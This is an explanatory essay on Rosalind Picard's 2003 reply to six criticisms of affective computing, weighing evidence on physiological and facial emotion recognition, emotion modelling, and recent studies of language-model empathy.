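# Rosalind Picard's 2003 paper "Affective computing: challenges" and her answers to skeptics

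## What was the paper answering, and why should computers deal with emotion at all?

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with emotion. Its researchers build machines that recognize emotion in people, express it, model it or respond to it. Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab, founded the field in the mid-1990s, and in 2003 she published a ten-page paper answering six objections to it.

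In her book *Affective Computing* (1997), which laid out the field, Picard defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". In her 1995 technical report of the same name, she had written only "influences". Adding "deliberately" narrows the definition, since any program that annoys its user influences emotion, and Picard expressly left how people feel about their computers out of the book.

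Affect includes emotions, moods, and states such as interest or pain. In a 1998 interview for First Monday's *FM Interviews*, Picard said she chose "affective" partly because it is broader than "emotional", since several theorists count attention and interest as affective phenomena without calling them emotions. "Emotional" also suggested irrational behavior to most people, and she liked that "affective" is easy to confuse with "effective".

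Picard came to emotion through computer vision, which she worked on after joining the MIT faculty in 1991. Her methods could help a system tell a dog from a cat, but not find what mattered to the person using it. Her reading in neuroscience suggested that the brain regions important for attention and memory were also important for emotion. In *Affective Computing*, a 2010 memoir that opened the first issue of the field's IEEE journal, she recalled that this was unwelcome news because she was coming up for tenure and took "emotional" to mean irrational. She looked for somebody else to take the subject on, "ideally male and established", but wrote the 1995 report anyway. A journal rejected it, and one reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. A Media Lab colleague jabbed a finger at his copy and called it crazy, and she overheard people at conferences whispering about the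 "weird stuff" she was doing. That August she renamed her research group "Affective Computing".

### The paper and its six criticisms

By 2003 the subject was respectable enough for the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* to give it a special issue, on applications of affective computing in human-computer interaction. There Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, replied to six numbered criticisms that she had not written herself. Eva Hudlicka, who also wrote the issue's opening article, composed them as a devil's advocate. Hudlicka built computer models of emotion, so the objections come from someone who knew where the field was weak and did not necessarily believe them. In short form they are:

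1. Emotion shows itself through too many channels, some out of reach (blood chemistry, brain activity) and others too uniform, for anyone to collect the necessary data soon.
2. People express emotion in such individual and variable ways that a machine has little hope of recognizing one person's state accurately.
3. Cognitive modelling has made little real progress, so valid models of emotion, which is subtler, are unlikely in the near future.
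4. Emotional expression needs a physical body, and computers without one cannot express emotion reliably or believably.
5. Emotions are private, so detecting or manipulating them is the "ultimate breach of ethics", and users will reject machines that do it.
6. Airplanes do not flap their wings, and computers need not copy human emotion, which causes more trouble than it is worth.

Before she takes these up, Picard separates showing an emotion from having one. Her first example is Spock, the half-Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*, who almost never shows emotion. Most viewers think he has none, but Leonard Nimoy, who played him, wrote that Spock did have emotions and was very good at suppressing them. Her second example is the Macintosh, which for years displayed a smiling face when it started up successfully, though few people thought it had feelings. Showing and having emotions are hard to separate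 in humans, but an engineer can build a computer that shows emotion without having any.

In the paper, Picard sets aside the question of whether a machine could ever feel emotions. She notes that she expressed serious doubt about it in her 1997 book, points to a later book chapter on what it would mean for a computer to "have" emotions, and says she does not plan to add to either.

### Airplanes do not flap their wings

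Criticism 6 comes last in the paper, but if it is right, there is much less reason to work on the problems raised in the other five. Hudlicka makes two claims in it. The first is that emotions and passions tend to be "more problematic than helpful" between humans, and may be an evolutionary dead end. The second is that even if emotion serves humans well, a designer may reach the same goals by other means, as aircraft designers did, and has no need to "contaminate" a purely logical computer.

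Picard treats the two claims differently. She regards the one about people as "solidly refuted", citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio, the psychologist Alice Isen, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, and Peter Salovey and John Mayer, who wrote on emotional intelligence. Their work, in her summary, supports vital roles for emotion in perception, decision-making, creativity, memory and social life. People miss this because they notice emotion only when it is extreme, as they notice the weather only when a blizzard gets in their way. The rest of the time, emotion still influences attention and choice, usually to good effect.

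The evidence is uneven, but LeDoux's experiments, which Picard described in her 1997 book, are good evidence that an emotional system is useful. Rats learned to fear a tone because a shock to the feet usually came with it. They still learned the fear after LeDoux's team removed their auditory cortex, but not after the team removed lower auditory regions. The team traced the learning to a path that runs from those lower regions to the amygdala, a structure central to emotion, without passing through the cortex. Picard's interpretation is that the brain has a quick, rough route, which makes a person jump away from a looming object, and a slower, more accurate one, which recognizes a moment later that the object was a beach ball.

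Other findings in the same chapter show that mood influences perception, but not that it improves it. When people write down words as they hear them, happy people are more likely to write "presents" than "presence", and sad people are more likely to write "banned" than "band". Isen's experiments, which found that positive affect improved even quite rational decision-making, come closer to supporting the reply.

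The argument relies mainly on Damasio's patients. Sloman's *Damasio's Error* (2009) retells the two famous cases. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the left frontal part of Phineas Gage's brain. Gage had been a capable foreman with a well-balanced mind. He survived, but he became impatient and capricious and could not settle on any plan. Elliot, a patient of Damasio's, suffered damage to much the same area from a tumor and the operation that followed. He still scored well on standard IQ tests, but he could not choose between equally good options, persisted with unimportant tasks, and lost his business, his savings and his family. Both men had also lost certain emotional reactions. Discover's *thinking faster* describes similar patients who could speak perfectly well, follow the logic of a problem and learn new things, but whose lives fell apart over day-to-day decisions.

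Damasio's explanation is that emotion biases choice. Endless conclusions follow from a set of premises, and logic alone cannot pick out which are worth drawing. Feelings about the options cut the search short, and a person without those feelings keeps searching. In the 1995 report, Picard called belief in "pure reason" a "logical howler" and noted that frontal-lobe patients spend inordinate amounts of time on decisions that other people make easily.

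Picard concedes that intelligence may not require emotion, even though every known intelligent creature has it. There may be a better way to regulate and guide machines, she writes, just as the wheel moves people around without having a precise human or animal equivalent. There might even be an alien intelligence with nothing like emotion. Some machines will need no emotional abilities, and others may improve with a few.

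This is milder than what she told First Monday in 1998, when she said that Data, the android in a later *Star Trek* series, is a misleading character because he still functions rationally with his emotion chip switched off. By 2003 she acknowledged that such a machine is possible.

The concession leaves much of affective computing intact, because much of the field concerns the user's emotions. A machine can respond to a person's anger without having any of its own. In the same interview, Picard imagined a computer that shows no emotion because the situation does not call for it, but still monitors its user's emotions so that it can adapt. She also proposed testing whether this is worth doing. Researchers would give a hundred people a problem to solve with a computer's help, equip half of the computers with emotional skills, and compare the human-computer pairs on accuracy, speed, enjoyment,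 what the person learned and whether the person wants to continue. The test does not depend on how human intelligence works, and criticism 6, which is about putting emotion into computers, does not apply to it.

Picard also worried that a computer that constantly ignores its user's clearly expressed frustration might do some of the harm that a person does by behaving that way. She based this on Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's finding that people treat computers socially. For example, people rate a computer tutor more kindly when the tutor itself asks for the rating than when an identical machine asks. Experiments had shown this politeness, but the harm was at that point a conjecture.

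### Sloman's objection

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, did not think the evidence about people supported the conclusion that Picard and many others drew from it. He reviewed her book for *AI Magazine* in 1999 and returned to the point for years. As Sloman reconstructs it, Damasio's argument is that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligence, so intelligence requires emotion. Sloman compares this to damaging a car's battery, which silences the horn and stops the car from starting because both depend on the battery, not because the car needs a working horn to start. In the same way, emotion and good judgment could both depend on some mechanism in the frontal lobes without either depending on the other.

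This argument is logically sound. We can test whether a car needs its horn to start by breaking only the horn and turning the key. The equivalent for the brain would be a person who had lost emotion but kept judgment, or the reverse. Gage and Elliot lost both, so their cases cannot provide that test. Sloman allows that the conclusion might still be true, since Damasio also offered a theory, but he finds the theory too narrow. It ties emotion to signals in the brain's representation of the body, and Sloman doubts that such signals could explain admiring a man's courage while envying his wealth, or grief that lasts for years while bodily states come and go.

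Sloman's own account treats emotion as a by-product. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, quote the key sentence of his 1999 review: "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions". Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, explains that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs a quick and fairly stupid process that can detect urgent trouble and interrupt slower processes. Any machine with such an alarm can get into states in which one part disrupts another, as happens in many of the states we call emotional in people. The need for an alarm does not imply a need for this disruption, which often interferes with sensible action.

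Much of the dispute depends on what "emotion" means. Del Pin (2020), in *Resenha do livro Affective computing, de Rosalind Picard*, notes that Sloman's review had already complained of ambiguity in Picard's definitions. If the word covers every goal and preference, "emotion is necessary for intelligence" is trivially true, because anything that chooses between options must prefer some to others, and evidence from brain-damaged patients isn't needed to show it. If the word covers only states like panic or rage, in which one process overrides another, the claim is substantive but probably false. According to Sloman, some people who make the claim are only defending the truism, while others are wishful thinkers who overlook the flaw in Damasio's reasoning.

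Picard published a response in 1999. Alvarado and colleagues, who worked at IBM and sided against Sloman, cite her for the point that emotional experience includes much more than the bodily changes Sloman had in mind. They add that even guilt, one of his examples of an emotion without physiology, brings a measurable stress response. Their main argument, an engineering one, is that a complex mind needs something to coordinate its layers, set priorities and handle situations its designer didn't anticipate. Emotion does this in animals, so a designer who removes it has to find a replacement.

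This suggests a third sense of "emotion", between Sloman's two, as a dedicated mechanism that runs through the whole system, marks what matters and redirects effort toward it. In this sense, the claim that intelligence needs emotion is neither trivial nor obviously false, and one could test it by building a capable machine without the mechanism. Alvarado and colleagues weaken their case a little by granting that a designer might call the coordinating part something other than emotion. If any part that does this job counts as emotion, the claim becomes closer to trivial.

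### Capable machines without an emotion system

Something close to that test has now happened. In her memoir, Picard recalled becoming increasingly convinced, before the 1995 report, that engineers' dreams of intelligent machines "would never succeed without incorporating insights about emotion". The AI systems of 2026 are strong at mathematics and programming, though their developers gave them no purpose-built emotion system. For those two kinds of work, her earlier conviction looks wrong, and the wheel comparison in her 2003 reply looks like the better guess.

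How far this vindicates criticism 6 again depends on the definition of emotion. Developers train these systems partly by reward, and some theorists, such as the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, explain emotion in terms of reward and punishment. The systems also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and researchers have found representations of emotion inside them. Nobody designed a component of these systems to be emotional, but they may still contain something that works like emotion. Even if machines can manage without emotion, that doesn't show that humans could, so these systems don't bear on the claim that emotion does people more harm than good.

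Damasio's patients kept their logic, knowledge and test scores, but Elliot lost the ability to see which task mattered and to stop deliberating. A long programming job requires some of that ability, so a computer's success at one does count in favor of criticism 6. Even a difficult proof is little evidence of it, because the person who poses the problem has already decided what is worth working on.

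## Can a computer tell what a person is feeling?

Criticisms 1 and 2 are both that machines will fail to recognize emotion. In the first, the reason is that the signals are inaccessible or too similar to tell apart. In the second, it is that expression varies too much from person to person and from one occasion to the next.

Picard compares computers with people, whose ability to recognize emotion she says varies a lot. Three-quarters of computer users in a 1999 MORI survey admitted to swearing at their computers, and most people easily recognize the emotion in such swearing. Writing down the emotional state of the next person you see is much harder. People often cannot find a word for their own emotional state, even though they have better access to it than anyone else.

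### Eight emotions from one person

Her main evidence is a 2001 experiment that Picard, Vyzas and Healey reported in *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*. Most researchers at the time recorded many people for one short session each and looked for averages. Picard's group recorded one person over many weeks to remove the differences between people. The experiment therefore doesn't address half of criticism 2, because the system was never tested on a second person.

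The one person was Jennifer Healey, Picard's doctoral student. Healey (2000) describes the procedure in *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*. Over 32 days she sat in an office for sessions of about half an hour, wearing four sensors that measured jaw muscle activity, skin conductance, pulse and breathing. A computer voice announced eight states in turn: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. She held each state for three to five minutes, pressing a finger sensor whenever she heard a click.

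The unusual list comes from the inventor Manfred Clynes, whom Picard had read about in the *Wall Street Journal*. His "sentograph" measured how people push on a fixed button. Clynes reported a characteristic push for each state, and Healey borrowed his method. To call up the emotions, she used the same images at each session, such as a particular person who made her angry, or lying in a hammock with her mother as a child. Fatigue sometimes weakened the anger, and sometimes she could not call up grief, or felt it so strongly that she struggled to confine it to its few minutes.

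Equipment failures left 20 complete sessions, or 160 episodes. Healey reduced the thousands of readings in each episode to eleven numbers, called features. One was the average activity of the jaw muscle. Four were the average and slope of skin conductance and of heart rate. The other six described breathing: its average, its variance and its strength in four frequency bands. Some features differed greatly between emotions. For example, the jaw reading was on average more than three times as high in anger as in reverence.

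Each episode then becomes a point in a space of eleven dimensions. A technique called Fisher projection looks for directions in that space along which episodes of the same emotion lie close together and different emotions lie far apart. If S_W measures the scatter within emotions and S_B the scatter between them, the directions w are the solutions of

$$S_W^{-1} S_B\, w = \lambda w$$

with the largest values of λ. Healey projected the points onto two such directions and gave each new point the label of the emotion whose cluster fitted it best. To test this, she held back one episode, built the classifier from the rest, classified the missing episode and repeated the process for the others.

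This worked for some sets of three emotions, with up to 87% correct for anger, grief and reverence, but not for all eight emotions. Elias Vyzas, another member of the group, then added 29 features. He combined Fisher projection with a search that adds features one at a time and drops any that stop helping. His best result was 130 of 160 episodes correct, or 81%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

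### Drift from day to day

In *Affective Pattern Classification*, Vyzas and Picard (1998) had identified the eight emotions with only about 49% accuracy, or 3.9 times chance. The readings for a single emotion often varied more from day to day than the readings for different emotions varied within a day. Some of this variation is unrelated to emotion, since washing one's hands changes the skin's conductance and fastening a breathing belt more tightly changes the baseline.

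Suppose a person's skin conductance is 4 when calm and 6 when angry on Monday, but 9 when calm and 11 when angry on Tuesday. A classifier that uses only the level would rate Tuesday's calm as angrier than Monday's anger. Rescaling each day's readings so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 makes calm 0 and anger 1 on both days. Healey rescaled skin conductance in this way and subtracted each session's average from the breathing signal. However, when a device is in use, the day's highest and lowest readings are not known in advance.

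The experiment is also relevant to criticism 1, that the signals are "too non-differentiated". Many psychologists, following a 1962 study by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, thought that bodily signals reveal only arousal. Picard replies that her group could also separate emotions with similar arousal but different valence. The full table of errors partly supports her. Anger and romantic love were both high in arousal, and the classifier confused one with the other only twice in 40 episodes. But it mistook grief for joy in 4 of 20 episodes. With her original features, Healey separated high from low arousal fairly well, but when she separated negative from positive emotions, she classified barely half of the negative ones correctly.

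Another weakness is that the eight states always came in the same order. Any signal that drifted steadily over half an hour would have helped the classifier tell late emotions from early ones, whatever Healey felt. The 81% accuracy shows that the recordings contained a good deal of usable information, but some of it may have been about how long the session had been running.

### Spoken digits and the weather

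Picard warns against concluding from this result that computers can recognize people's emotions with 80% accuracy. The classifier had to choose among eight categories, one of which was always correct. She compares this to early speech recognition, when a person spoke a digit from one to eight into a microphone and the computer identified it. Her group had captured something like the changes that a cold or a cup of coffee makes to a voice, but they were still a long way from the equivalent of understanding continuous speech from any speaker.

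Picard thinks emotion is also harder to recognize than speech because emotions shade into one another and often no agreed answer exists, whereas words are discrete and a listener can usually find out whether he heard one correctly. She borrows an analogy from the psychologist Jerome Kagan, who compared emotion to weather. Wind, temperature and humidity vary all the time, and occasionally they combine into a storm that has a name. Fear and anger are like storms, but most of the time people are in states with no special name, just as most weather is merely "partly cloudy".

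Picard expects machines to recognize intense emotions at least as well as people can label them. She does not expect this for the states in between, which people may have no labels for. By 2003 her group had therefore turned from states like joy and anger to more practical ones, such as the state of a person whose program keeps causing annoying problems. That state may mix several emotions, but a machine can detect it and respond if its pattern is distinctive. A designer could measure how frustrating two interfaces are and publish the results alongside price and performance.

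This is a sensible retreat from naming emotions. It judges the machine by whether its guess helps rather than whether it found the true emotion. Picard remarks that even a dog appears to respond to its owner's bad day, presumably without a sophisticated model of affect.

A computer that can converse can ask people how they feel. Timothy Bickmore, then a doctoral student, built a relational agent for people on a month-long exercise program. A relational agent is a conversational character designed to form a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. This one asked users about their feelings and sometimes responded with concern. Users rated it higher on trust and likeability than a version without these social skills. Picard presents this as evidence that limited abilities can be enough. That seems right, but the agent's success is little evidence that sensors can detect feelings.

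### Out of the laboratory

Healey's thesis contains an early test of the method in ordinary life. She built a wearable system small enough to fit in a satchel and recorded the same four kinds of signal through a normal day. Movement obscured the signals. Muscle tension in her left shoulder was high in the morning because she was carrying the computer on that side. At 9:30 her skin conductance jumped as she noted "coffee", and she could not tell whether the jump was caused by an emotion, the caffeine, movement or the pressure of the cup against the electrodes. Her pulse became hard to detect when her arms swung as she walked.

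Picard had more success in a car, where people mostly sit still. Using data from more than 36 hours of driving, her algorithms recognized drivers' stress with 96% accuracy when driving conditions defined the stress level, and 89% when questionnaires did. But city driving involves more movement than resting in a parked car, so the algorithms may have learned partly from the physical work of driving. Still, the result fits Picard's retreat to a narrower claim, since the algorithms recognized one useful state in one kind of situation.

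### Do emotions have signatures?

A machine can recognize anger in a stranger only if different people's anger has something in common that the machine can measure. Some psychologists compare this common pattern to a fingerprint, which still identifies its owner even if it is smudged.

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (2018), Siegel, Sands and colleagues looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating. Emotions affected the body, with average increases on 59.4% of the measures. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied considerably within each emotion. How experimenters induced the emotion, for instance with films or imagery, explained little of this variation.

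Their explanation is that the body prepares for whatever action the situation demands. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, and each needs a different response from the heart and lungs. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* (2023), however, finds some clear patterns in earlier research: the branch of the nervous system that readies the body for action dominates in fear and anger, and the branch that conserves energy dominates in contentment and sadness. A machine could use that difference, but not to tell fear from anger or contentment from sadness.

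The results of the 2001 experiment are compatible with all this. Healey thought of the same person whenever she needed to be angry, so the classifier may have learned how one woman reacts to one recurring thought. Her body could react to that thought consistently even if anger in general has no distinctive physical pattern. But criticism 2 has held up well here, because a new user would have to train the system from the beginning, and training it on anger at a colleague might not help it recognize anger at a traffic jam.

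Faces have had more attention than bodies, since cameras are everywhere. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence that people make a particular face for each of six common emotions, such as a scowl in anger or a smile in happiness. They asked how often the expected face appears when the emotion is present (reliability) and how rarely it appears otherwise (specificity). In a meta-analysis they cite, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 participants, the expected face appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average, though this was more than chance. The figure ranged from 15% to 25% across emotions.

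Even winning does not reliably produce the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. In two field studies of judo winners, 8 of 55 fighters showed it in the first and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, has given different figures for how often people scowl when they are angry. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, she says it is about 25% of the time, and that people also scowl when concentrating. The figure in Northeastern Global News' *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* is 30%, for adults in urban cultures.

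How much a facial expression reveals also depends on its specificity, or how rarely it appears without the emotion, and most studies do not report this. Suppose a person is angry in 10% of moments, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. In 1,000 moments, the person will scowl 25 times when angry (25% of 100) and 45 times when not (5% of 900), so only 25 of the 70 scowls, or 36%, mean anger. If the person scowled in 35% of angry moments instead, the share would rise to 44%, and a machine that took every scowl for anger would still be wrong about most scowls.

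A scowl raises the chance that a person is angry from 10% to 36%. That is enough for a program to offer help or ask a question, but far from enough for an employer or a court to conclude that somebody is angry. Picard had roughly the first use in mind when she wrote that a forecast better than chance leaves fewer people in a storm without an umbrella.

The same distinction helps with a later dispute. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its complete expected facial expression at .13, or .23 if partial expressions count, and concluded that the two do not reliably go together. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. An association can be strong enough to matter to a psychologist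 but too weak to tell what an individual is feeling from their face.

Some evidence conflicts with Picard's weather analogy, which implies that intense emotions, like storms, should be the easiest to recognize. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors portraying emotions across many scenarios. Their faces matched some emotions moderately well, but specificity was lower in the high-intensity scenarios. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett also shows a woman's face that does not look triumphant when seen alone, though it is Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open.

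The evidence is against reading emotion from the face alone, which people are not very good at either. It doesn't rule out a machine that also uses information about the situation. A machine that had the score of the match would have a better chance of interpreting Williams's face correctly.

A deeper difficulty is scoring such a machine, because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, no objective measure can confirm that a person is angry. Scientists rely on what the person reports, what observers think, or their own assumptions about what makes people angry. An "accuracy" of 81% is therefore agreement with somebody's judgment. In Healey's case, it was agreement with the emotion she was trying to produce, though she said she did not always produce it.

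### Emotion as something people make together

Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007) argue in *How emotion is made and measured* that the mistake comes earlier, in treating emotion as information at all. They argue that much of affective computing assumes an emotion is a definite state inside a person, which a machine can detect and transmit like a message. They think people often work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react. A vague sensation may become anger or disappointment only in the course of a conversation.

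They also argue that culture shapes emotions themselves, as well as their names. On the Pacific atoll of Ifaluk, the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied *song*, which she translates as "justifiable anger". People feel it when somebody takes too much food at a communal meal or shirks shared work, and fear of provoking it deters others from breaking the rules. A person needs to know the community's rules to feel *song*, so a sensor that picked up a racing heart would detect only part of the emotion.

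The difference matters for design. One system they discuss films a person typing an instant message, assigns the face to one of seven states and sends a matching cartoon. Another, EmoteMail, shows rough snapshots of the writer's face beside each paragraph of an email, with a color indicating how long the paragraph took to write. It leaves the interpretation to the reader, who may know the writer well and can interpret the pictures better than a classifier could. Two of the critique's authors had worked on Miro, a wall display that turned office workers' reported moods into an abstract painting. People usually misread the painting, but they talked about the office while trying to interpret it, and one suggested that everybody was stressed about grant deadlines.

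Boehner and colleagues acknowledge that Picard wrote in 1997 that we can never know exactly how someone else is feeling and must always infer it. They go further and argue that there may be nothing settled to infer until people have interacted. This seems right for some emotions but overstated for others. A driver whose car skids on ice can be frightened without interacting with anyone. Picard's shift to states such as frustration with a program also avoids much of the objection, because the situation defines the state and nobody has to decide what the person really feels. The critique applies most strongly to systems that label a stranger's face with a single word such as "sad".

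### Systems in 2025 and 2026

Such systems are still common. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005 emotion-recognition software rated the *Mona Lisa* 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when people smiled. The article points out that detecting a smile is not the same as detecting amusement, and that machine learning has not settled whether each emotion has a distinctive facial expression. Software can get better at detecting smiles without smiles becoming a more reliable sign of happiness.

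Newer claims are bolder. DeGeurin (2025), in *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)*, describes a stretchy, Band-Aid-sized patch from Penn State researchers that predicts how a person feels from small physical changes. A patch has one advantage over a camera, because people can control their faces more easily than their sweat. But a change people cannot hide may still have a cause other than emotion, as Healey found with her coffee cup. To show that the patch reads hidden feelings, the researchers would have to test it during ordinary days, on people whose data was not used to train it, and count the false alarms.

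In December 2026, Prada's *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages* reported that researchers had used AI to analyze married couples' expressions and found subtle patterns linked to marital happiness. Even if the link is real, it may be of little use for judging a particular couple. If unhappy marriages are a minority among the couples tested, even a fairly good detector will misclassify many happy couples as unhappy, for the same reason that most scowls in the example above were not signs of anger.

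## Can a machine model, show or have emotions?

In criticisms 3 and 4, skeptics turn from the user's emotions to the machine's and deny that anyone can soon model emotion or make a computer show it convincingly. Picard left the question of whether a machine could have emotions to her book chapter.

### Modelling emotion without a full theory

Hudlicka gives several reasons for criticism 3. Most of the data on how emotion affects decisions came from artificial laboratory tasks and might not apply elsewhere. Researchers disagreed about the mechanisms. Existing models used stereotyped personalities unlike those of real people. Nobody understood well how a person's situation affects the way they express emotion.

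Picard replies that machine vision had much the same problems. Some researchers wanted to understand human sight, and others wanted to build machines that see. The two groups learned from each other, and the builders made many useful systems even though neither group fully understood how people see. She expects work on emotion to go the same way, and some of the solutions to be useful even if they don't follow nature's mechanisms.

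She adds that some levels of detail are easier to model than others. Scientists knew too little about how molecules carry emotional signals around the body to model that process. But they knew some of the functions of emotion, such as guiding attention and steering choices away from harmful options, and an engineer can build something that performs those functions.

Picard's example is a one-of-a-kind robot made by Stan Winston Studios, for which Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab was developing a controller. The robot had 61 degrees of freedom, meaning it could move in 61 independent ways, and some of its possible movements were undesirable. It was also expensive and hard to repair, so its puppeteers had to take care not to damage it. Breazeal wanted to give it internal warnings that would stop it from damaging itself, much as fear and pain protect an animal.

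Hudlicka doubted that valid models were near, and Picard replies by promising useful ones, which is a different standard. Usefulness is enough for the robot, whose controller the studio can judge by its repair bills. But a warning system that saves on repairs is little evidence about human fear until somebody compares it with what people do. It also resembles the alarm that Sloman thought a robot could need without needing emotion.

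The comparison with vision has still held up well. Machine vision has since advanced mainly by learning from huge numbers of examples, without a complete theory of sight, and language models have learned a good deal about emotion from text in a similar way.

### Smiling at the wrong time

On criticism 4, Picard agrees that showing emotion takes a body, but says this is true of all human expression. Nobody can even give the derivative of sin(x) without a body, since thinking is a physical process in the brain. She adds that computers have bodies too, though very different from ours. R2-D2, the robot in *Star Wars*, conveys emotion with cute noises, and Disney's animators made Aladdin's magic carpet convey emotion too.

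The carpet is weaker evidence than she suggests, because human animators who knew the whole story chose its every movement. A computer has to select its own movements, which Picard considers much harder than having a suitable body. People think somebody who smiles at the wrong time is stupid, and computers could not yet detect when a smile was inappropriate. Her example is Microsoft's animated paperclip, an office assistant that looked joyful right after annoying people, sometimes while they were searching for a way to turn it off.

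In her talk slides *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, Picard (2005) described a character with the same manners. It barges into your office when you are busy, offers useless advice and ignores your growing annoyance. When you tell it to go away, it winks and does a little dance. In her notes on the story, Picard separates the character's failure to recognize your emotion from its failure to respond appropriately. The problems in criticisms 1 and 2 therefore return here, because a program that cannot detect its user's annoyance has no signal to stop smiling.

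One way around this is to ask people how they feel. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) had 70 people test a web game. For half of them, the character on the screen kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the network were slow. After five minutes, everyone filled in one of three questionnaires on the computer. One didn't cover their feelings. Another let them report problems and vent. The third also asked how frustrated they were, gave replies to match, such as "That must feel lousy", let them correct the computer's impression, and included an apology. Everyone then played a deliberately boring version without delays for at least three minutes, and up to 20 if they liked.

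People who received the sympathetic answers played significantly longer than people in either of the other conditions. Venting alone made no significant difference. Klein and colleagues interpret the extra playing time as relief from frustration. However, the answers also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays and so had less frustration to relieve. People may just be more willing to stay with a computer that responds to what they tell it. With only 11 or 12 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a stronger effect on the frustrated players.

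### A month with Laura

Bickmore's month-long trial of his relational agent tested whether such an effect lasts. It randomly assigned 101 people to three groups, and 89 completed the month. Everyone recorded their daily exercise and wore a pedometer. Two of the groups also talked for about ten minutes a day with Laura, an animated exercise adviser on their home computers, choosing their replies from menus. In the relational version, Laura made small talk and jokes, sympathized, and referred to earlier conversations. The control version gave the same kind of advice with almost none of this. The third group had no adviser.

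On days 7 and 27, participants completed a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the working relationship between a therapist and a client. On the part about liking and trust, the relational agent scored 4.51 against the control agent's 4.30 on day 7, and 4.64 against 4.33 on day 27, on a seven-point scale. These differences are small, and the one on day 7 is significant only by a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. Picard also reports higher ratings for respect, the feeling that the agent cared and willingness to continue, even though users rightly doubted that it had any feelings. More strikingly, when given the choice on the last day, 69% of the relational group told Laura that they would miss her, compared with 35% of the control group.

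The relational skills did not make people exercise more. Toward the end of the month, users of the relational agent were active for at least 30 minutes on 6.22 days a week, compared with 6.25 for users of the control agent. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura reached 30 minutes on 5.66 days a week, compared with 3.36 for those with no adviser, so a daily conversation may well have helped.

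### Language models and empathy

Laura could respond only to what its designers had put in the menus, whereas a language model, which learns to write by predicting text, can respond to anything a person types. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, which newer ones have since overtaken. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. This is a real ability, but the tests are easier than Picard's problem in one way, because a written question already describes the situation, while the paperclip would have had to notice that somebody was annoyed.

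Models also do well at comforting people. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, participants chose a reply from one of two decks of cards, truthfully marked "human" and "AI". They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies.

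Some of that gap reflects who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, five undergraduate research assistants each wrote 40 of them. The third study used replies that raters had picked for quality or trained crisis responders had written, and the AI's lead shrank to only about 0.2 points.

Readers also rate a reply lower if they think a machine wrote it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), advice scored 3.08 for emotional empathy when labelled as AI-generated and 3.41 when labelled as human, whoever had written it. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which this penalty roughly cancelled out the benefit of the AI's better wording, so people felt equally heard by the AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

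In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem in people. Their 968 participants offered support to a language model playing someone in trouble, and reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. Personalized coaching from a language model improved their replies. Like Spock, the participants had feelings they did not show, but they were not trying to hide them.

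Contrary to Criticism 4, a computer therefore doesn't need a body to express emotion believably, because text is enough. These studies are weaker evidence about timing, because the experimenter decided in each case that a comforting reply was due. The model had no opportunity to intrude, or to be cheerful when it should have kept quiet.

### The four components of emotion

Picard's chapter, "What does it mean for a computer to 'have' emotions?", divides emotion into four components. *Emotional appearance* is behavior that looks emotional, such as the Macintosh's smile. *Multi-level emotion generation* covers the different ways emotions arise, from a quick jump away from a looming object to worry that comes from thinking something through. *Emotional experience* is the conscious feeling. *Mind-body interaction* is the way emotion and memory, attention, decisions and the body influence each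 other.

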